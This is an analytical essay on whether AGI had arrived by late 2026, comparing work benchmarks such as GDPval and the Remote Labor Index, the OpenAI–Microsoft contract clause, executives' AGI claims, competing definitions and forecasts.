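GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, comes closest to counting tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning at least 60% of their tasks involve a computer. This gave them 44 of the 831 occupations in the federal wage data. Workers in those 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

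Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modeled on their own work. One is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Two experts agreed on which was better only 71% of the time, so the scores depend partly on taste.

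When OpenAI released the test, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The charter requires AI to outperform people, so the 60% figure is more relevant, and it is still a majority.

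That seems to be the newest published score from human graders. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models but ranks them only against one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against a person. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 1,600. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means Opus would win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

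### Whole projects

The *Remote Labor Index* comes closer to counting jobs because it tests whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work and what the professional delivered. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633.

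An AI completes a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

When the benchmark launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. No score for Astra or any later model seems to be public. Some of the improvement may come from better harnesses. The first agents had an hour per project, but the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their work.

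### Why the results differ

GPT-5.2 took both tests, with very different results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | A single task | A whole freelance project |
| Source | Experts' versions of their own work | Mostly work that clients had paid for |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
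| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Best score from human graders | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The type of output probably explains much of the difference. AI is better at text than at video or 3D design, both of which are common in the Remote Labor Index. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was so crude and misshapen that a client who opened the file would have rejected the work.

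METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects get longer. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some coding projects that take people a long time.

The clutter of real work seems to matter too. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, in which an AI does banking, consulting and legal tasks in a folder full of irrelevant files. The tasks take a person only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. This is weaker evidence, because the test's makers adjusted the tasks to be hard for models. But results are similar on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments in which the agent has to search a client's records and notice issues the client may have missed. Claude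 Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, the highest rate, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI sells data to AI companies. There are also no scores for human tax preparers, so the results can't show whether people do better than the models.

Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that ranked models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times its real score. This suggests AI judges can help compare models but can't yet establish whether AI outperforms people.

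Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests independence much. The AI receives complete instructions and all the files it needs, then hands in its work once. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context, and workers often have to find out for themselves what the task is. Brand and Burnham think even top scores would mean people were delegating more tasks and spending more time checking the results, and wouldn't show that AI could replace whole jobs.

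GDPval suggests that models had already passed the halfway mark by February if "most" refers to clearly specified digital tasks, the reading most favorable to AI. If it refers to whole projects, the best published score is far below half.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the word "AGI" financial consequences. The newsletter Tech Trenches cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This threshold measures business success rather than ability, so a hugely popular narrow product could meet it, while a far more capable system that OpenAI gave away would not.

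The companies announced new terms on October 28, 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The joint statement from OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft lists what depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would be the only one to offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models until AGI.
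- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves would run through 2032 either way. The statement didn't name the panel's members or the definition they would use.

The clause lasted six more months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Microsoft published the same terms. Neither announcement mentions AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the clause is gone. OpenAI's new principles, published that month, also emphasize AGI less than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

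Tech Trenches notes that only 129 days passed between the new contract and OpenAI's first talk of an "AGI era," though it doesn't claim to know the motive. The timing is weak evidence of opportunism. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft if the panel had agreed that AGI had arrived. By September it no longer had that reason to make the claim, though it still had an interest in publicity, and under the new contract no panel would check the claim.

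### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, he told reporters that people might look back on this as the time when AGI arrived, and that "it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

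Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a New Stack report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold."

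The launch materials didn't show that Astra met the charter's definition. Tech Trenches and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* both noted that the materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The omission makes the claim harder to check, though it doesn't show that Astra did badly.

Brockman's main argument was about computer use. Until recently, engineers had to write a connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs had no way to connect. Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, so it can in principle operate any software. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. This is a good argument that Astra's abilities are broad, but it doesn't show that Astra can do the work well without supervision.

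### Jensen Huang's two claims

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was more direct when he wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived," congratulated OpenAI and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia sells those chips, and OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of them, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

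Huang had made a similar claim in March, with a much looser test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Huang said that AGI by this measure already existed. His example was an agent that creates a popular app, which could be worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away." He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

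Few people could start a billion-dollar company, but an agent could pass this test with an app that became popular by luck, without having to keep it going through any trouble. Huang's example was also hypothetical. The shops and online businesses that AI agents have actually run mostly lost money.

Huang doesn't seem to attach much importance to the word either. According to TechSpot, he called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call shortly before his September post. He also said on the call that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but AI limited to certain tasks is hard to call general.

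### The replies

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat," according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

Forrester objects that Marcus had helped write a different definition, based on ten human abilities, and that parts of the bet are closer to superintelligence. Even if Forrester is right about the bet, this doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about Huang, because a claim without a definition can't be checked against anyone's standard.

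Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use as much computing power on the simplest query as today's models do. That may be a good account of intelligence, but OpenAI's definition concerns how well an AI works, not how it learned.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to Wozniak's coffee test. It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI and that no test for it is generally accepted. Astra had results on several of the proposed measures, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Nobody had tried Astra directly on others, such as the imitation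 game, for which the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. An internal model more capable than Astra found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to check it. OpenAI might be able to count both models together because its charter says "systems", in the plural, but Brockman was talking about Astra.

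### How well the claims hold up

The claims are easiest to defend if "general" means the opposite of "narrow." One model can draft contracts, design circuits, write software and do research mathematics, and it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people needed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, so by his standard it existed well before Brockman's claim.

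There is also a reasonable case that Astra meets the charter's definition. Seven months before Astra came out, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's in 60% of GDPval comparisons, and Astra is a much stronger model. If "economically valuable work" means clearly defined tasks at a computer, Astra may well outperform people at most of it.

But the charter also requires high autonomy, and much of the economy's work is physical. Even on computer work, Astra scored below 50% on AutomationBench, though that was about three times its predecessor's score. Astra passed fewer than one in 20 attempts at Surge AI's tax assignments, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. These results make it unlikely that Astra met OpenAI's definition if "most" refers to whole jobs. OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing Astra's GDPval score, but even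 a perfect score would cover only self-contained tasks in 44 mostly digital occupations.

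## When each definition counts AGI as reached

Whether AI meets OpenAI's definition depends on what "most" work means. Under one of the other definitions, AGI arrived years ago, while under another it can't arrive until AI is able to mine its own quartz and make its own chips.

The table shows whether AI systems as of December 2026 meet each of the main definitions. "Arguably met" means that they meet the definition on one reasonable reading but not on another. "Not met" includes definitions that nobody has properly tested, because anyone who announces AGI should have to demonstrate it.

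| Definition | Threshold | What would show it met | Verdict and deciding fact | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Many kinds of task, at any level of skill | Reasonable attempts at unlike tasks | Met. Language models have done this for years | None needed |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult, on most non-physical tasks | Blind comparisons with skilled workers | Arguably met. GPT-5.2 Pro equaled or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons, but only on well-specified tasks | None found |
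| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most valuable work | Unsupervised work across the economy | Arguably met for single digital tasks. Not met for whole projects, where the best score is 15.8% | Brockman thinks it has happened |
| Always-on agent (Shipper) | Worth running continuously | Owners who leave agents on because it pays | Arguably met. Such agents are on sale, but nobody has published how much help they need | None found |
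| Resilient independence | Several kinds of demanding goal, for a long time, without rescue | Month-long trials with surprise disturbances | Not met. People had to correct or rescue the agents that ran real shops | None found |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Every mental task people can typically do | No failures on thousands of tasks, or in a long search for one | Not met. Legg said in September that it was too early to announce AGI | 65% before 2028 (Legg) |
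| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% on all ten | An official score | Not met. The last official score is GPT-5's 57% | 50% chance of a 95% score by the end of 2028 (Khoja) |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Learns anything people can, as efficiently | New skills of every kind | Not met. Models have mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which sample only a few skills | None found |
| All human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Includes the best scientists' and artists' creativity | General relativity, from what people knew in 1911 | Not met. No AI has come up with a theory like that | 2028 or 2029 (Hassabis) |
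| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Could copy itself indefinitely without people | AI and robots running the whole supply chain | Not met. People still run the mines, chip factories and power plants | Better than even by early 2036 (Cotra) |

Apart from Shipper's, the definitions that AI has met or arguably met accept success at short, clearly described tasks. Most of the others require AI to keep working for weeks or to do something very few people have ever done. In spring 2026, Todd found AI worse than almost everyone at managing jobs longer than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. He also listed simple web navigation, but newer models are much better at it.

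### The forecasts

In December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The change may be larger than 15 percentage points, because "by 2028" could include 2028 itself, while "before 2028" left only 13 months.

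In December 2025, Hassabis told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. In October 2026, he said it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. The midpoint of his range moved four years earlier, from about mid-2033 to spring 2029. He has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously.

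An easier definition could explain some of the change in Hassabis's forecast. In the January interview that Marcus quotes, Hassabis included physical intelligence in his definition of AGI. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives his October definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't mention physical ones, though the article may have left them out. Marcus prefers Hassabis's January forecast and expects no AGI this decade.

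Hassabis's standard is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, Legg's interval between the two would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so Hassabis now expects it at least two years sooner than Legg's figures imply.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Her threshold is probably the hardest in the table, yet many people expect much easier ones to take longer to reach.

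The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that covered only non-physical work. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

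Those dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI will arrive at some point. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, then the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects something at least as capable much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. This threshold has no limit on cost, but that can't explain a gap of two decades, and the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

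Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on a later estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

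Their forecasts have moved a lot as a result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives January 2030 as Eli Lifland's August median for AI that could take over all of a leading company's coding. Three months later, he expected AI to replace the company's researchers too, a harder task, in 2027. Forecasts that change this quickly in response to one estimate could change back.

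### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions that use tests instead of a general description. For each, forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a single AI system that can pass every test on a list.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
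| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to), and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a wide-ranging set of exam questions |
| Programming | Nothing | Solve 90% of interview-level problems on the first try |
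| Practical test | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The dates come from a list that Metaculus published in the second half of 2026. Metaculus had shown a median of June 2028 for weakly general AI earlier that year, and June 2033 for general AI in October 2025. Both forecasts have since moved earlier.

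The two medians are a little over three years apart, probably in large part because of the model car test. Language models may already be able to pass the exam and programming tests, but assembling small parts requires a dexterous robot. A definition that covered only mental tasks would leave out the assembly test.

The weaker question also depends on somebody running the tests and announcing the result. Until then, a model that could pass all four wouldn't count. This requirement could cause a long delay, since nobody had tried Astra on some of the older tests the AGI Society looked at.

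Neither question requires resilient independence. A system could hold a convincing two-hour conversation and build the car but still need an engineer's help every day. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, raises a similar worry, that a rigid model unable to develop new abilities might pass. Traders gave a 76% chance that the winning system wouldn't seem general enough to the question's author, but so few people traded that the figure is weak evidence.

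### AGI for a minute, a day or a month

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale based on time. He defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage or look up a fact. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and learn new software. A one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a startup, and a one-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because people can split most longer projects into shorter parts.

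By this measure, one-day AGI arguably exists for digital work. GDPval's tasks take an expert most of a day, and graders usually preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work. One-month AGI looks much further off, since agents still fail at most of the Remote Labor Index's projects, which take people less than a week on average.

The choice of t can change the date of AGI by more than a year. Suppose the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated for METR's time horizon in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). A working month is about 167 hours, or 20.9 times as long as an 8-hour working day, so going from one-day to one-month tasks takes log₂(20.9) ≈ 4.4 doublings, or about 17.5 months. If AI reached the one-day level in January 2027, it would reach the one-month level around June 2028.

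| Threshold | Wait after the one-hour level, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 12 months | 17 months |
| One month (167 hours) | 30 months | 41 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 44 months | 60 months |

The 5.5-month column uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier estimate. If each doubling took a year, moving the threshold from a day to a month would push back the date for AGI by more than four years, so the choice of definition matters more when progress is slow. If progress is very fast, the dates for most definitions could fall within a year or two of each other.

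The illustration is limited because METR's tasks are mostly software, while Ngo's scale covers most cognitive work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to about a fifth, which would add another nine months. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for a month-long job that people can't easily repeat.

Doublings may also get faster. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say that disagreement about this kind of acceleration can lead to very different forecasts. They also don't know what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. In April Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months,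 that change alone would bring the date of full automation forward by about six months.

Nor does a month of work consist of 20 separate days, as the shop trials showed, because earlier decisions keep having consequences.

### Which threshold will come first

AI will probably reach resilient independence before full human-level ability if it can work around its weaknesses. For example, a mail-order agent might ask for measurements instead of photographs. The minimal version of resilient independence requires only a few kinds of work, so such an agent could meet it without being a minimal AGI.

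AI could also reach full human-level ability before it can act independently, because training works best where a computer can check the answer. Tests supply many such tasks, but a month of running a shop supplies very few, and the consequences of a bad decision may not appear for weeks. AI could then pass nearly every test of ability while still needing a person to rescue it from a dishonest supplier. Results from 2026 suggest this order, since models reached almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and solved a Millennium problem while an AI-run café was selling one kind of wrapped chocolate.

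A third possibility is that one missing ability holds back both kinds of AI. Poor memory, for example, hampered the shop agents and is also on Hassabis's list of obstacles to his much more demanding kind of AGI. An AI that could learn from months of experience, as people do, might run a shop far better and overcome several of its remaining weaknesses on human tests. Automated AI research could also fix many weaknesses at once, and the AI Futures forecasts depend on AI speeding up research in this way.

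An AI that truly met Legg's definition of minimal AGI should already have resilient independence, at least in work that doesn't need a body. Minimal AGI could appear to come first only if the test for it left out long jobs.

AI will most likely meet definitions based on short tasks first, then those that require a modest form of resilient independence, then minimal AGI. Replacing people in most whole jobs would probably come later, since jobs require both a wide range of abilities and dealing with problems as they arise. Hassabis's standard and self-sufficiency would probably come later still. The least certain part of this guess is the gap between resilient independence and minimal AGI, which could be a few weeks if the same breakthrough produces both. The guess would be wrong if Legg's testers could find no failures in the next models on short tasks, but those models still couldn't keep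 a shop running.

Proving resilient independence may also take longer than achieving it. Testers can give a model thousands of exam questions in an afternoon, but a month-long trial takes a month no matter how many copies of the model they run.

### Whether to drop the word

Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones, and Cotra tries to avoid the word because it "practically begs to be watered down." Cotra also thinks phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" are too bland, since people can agree on the wording while imagining completely different machines. Their disagreement becomes obvious when they picture a world in which everyone has died and the chip factories are still running.

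The AI Futures Project uses a series of named milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** the AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.
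- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial Superintelligence:** AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the last of these more simply, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

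These milestones are better than "AGI" for thinking about how AI might speed up its own development, because each could help bring about the next. They are still hard to observe. The first two depend on what a company would choose in a situation it will probably never face, and the third requires a scale that can show one researcher's lead to be twice as large as another's. Cotra expects her own milestone to be hard to observe too, and thinks there will be a period when nobody can tell whether the few people still working are replaceable.

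Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They argue that a shared name creates an "illusion of consensus" and hides choices about what society should want. OpenAI's definition, for example, treats economic value as the goal. They also describe a "generality debt," in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them.

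That is good advice for deciding what to build, but it doesn't follow that everyone else should give up the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare AGI with privacy and fairness, and accept that an idea can be useful while people dispute its meaning.

According to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, Henry Papadatos of the French nonprofit SaferAI told The Guardian in January that the term "AGI" made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general. This objection is strong if "general" only means "not narrow," but weaker if AGI means human-level ability or resilient independence, since neither has arrived.

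Todd would like people to switch to a more precise term but understands why they don't. Almost all searches are for "AI" or "AGI," and the alternatives also have faults. "Transformative AI" doesn't specify what would cause the transformation, and "human-level AI," which Toner has suggested, could mislead if AI transforms the world while remaining very uneven. Todd also worries that announcing AGI too early makes people complacent, because they will see an ordinary economy and conclude that AGI was never a big deal. But the term "AGI" is less well known than his argument suggests. By his own figures, only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference and 10% of the public seemed to know what the letters stood for.

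People can keep using the term "AGI" as long as they say which definition they mean, but nothing important should depend on the term alone. OpenAI and Microsoft reached the same conclusion about their contract, which now relies on calendar dates and a payment cap.

### Predictions that people can score

The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction in a year's time. The report normally grades its own predictions strictly. Of its ten predictions from the year before, it judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

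Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also too inexact to assign a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore states a more exact version and puts its probability at about 6%. It also calls for intermediate predictions, so that people could see a forecast going wrong before the deadline.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts against measurable targets and found that most had been too cautious. He had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000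 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like a Millennium problem was around 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, although AI beat the median forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on total output or employment by now.

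These scores show whose expectations were wrong and by how much, which an argument about whether AGI has arrived cannot do. FrontierMath results are easy to measure, but they don't show whether an agent needs human help to keep working. For resilient independence, a better forecasting target would be how long an agent runs a real business before a person has to step in. Forecasters could start by predicting when that time will first exceed a month in 80% of trials.
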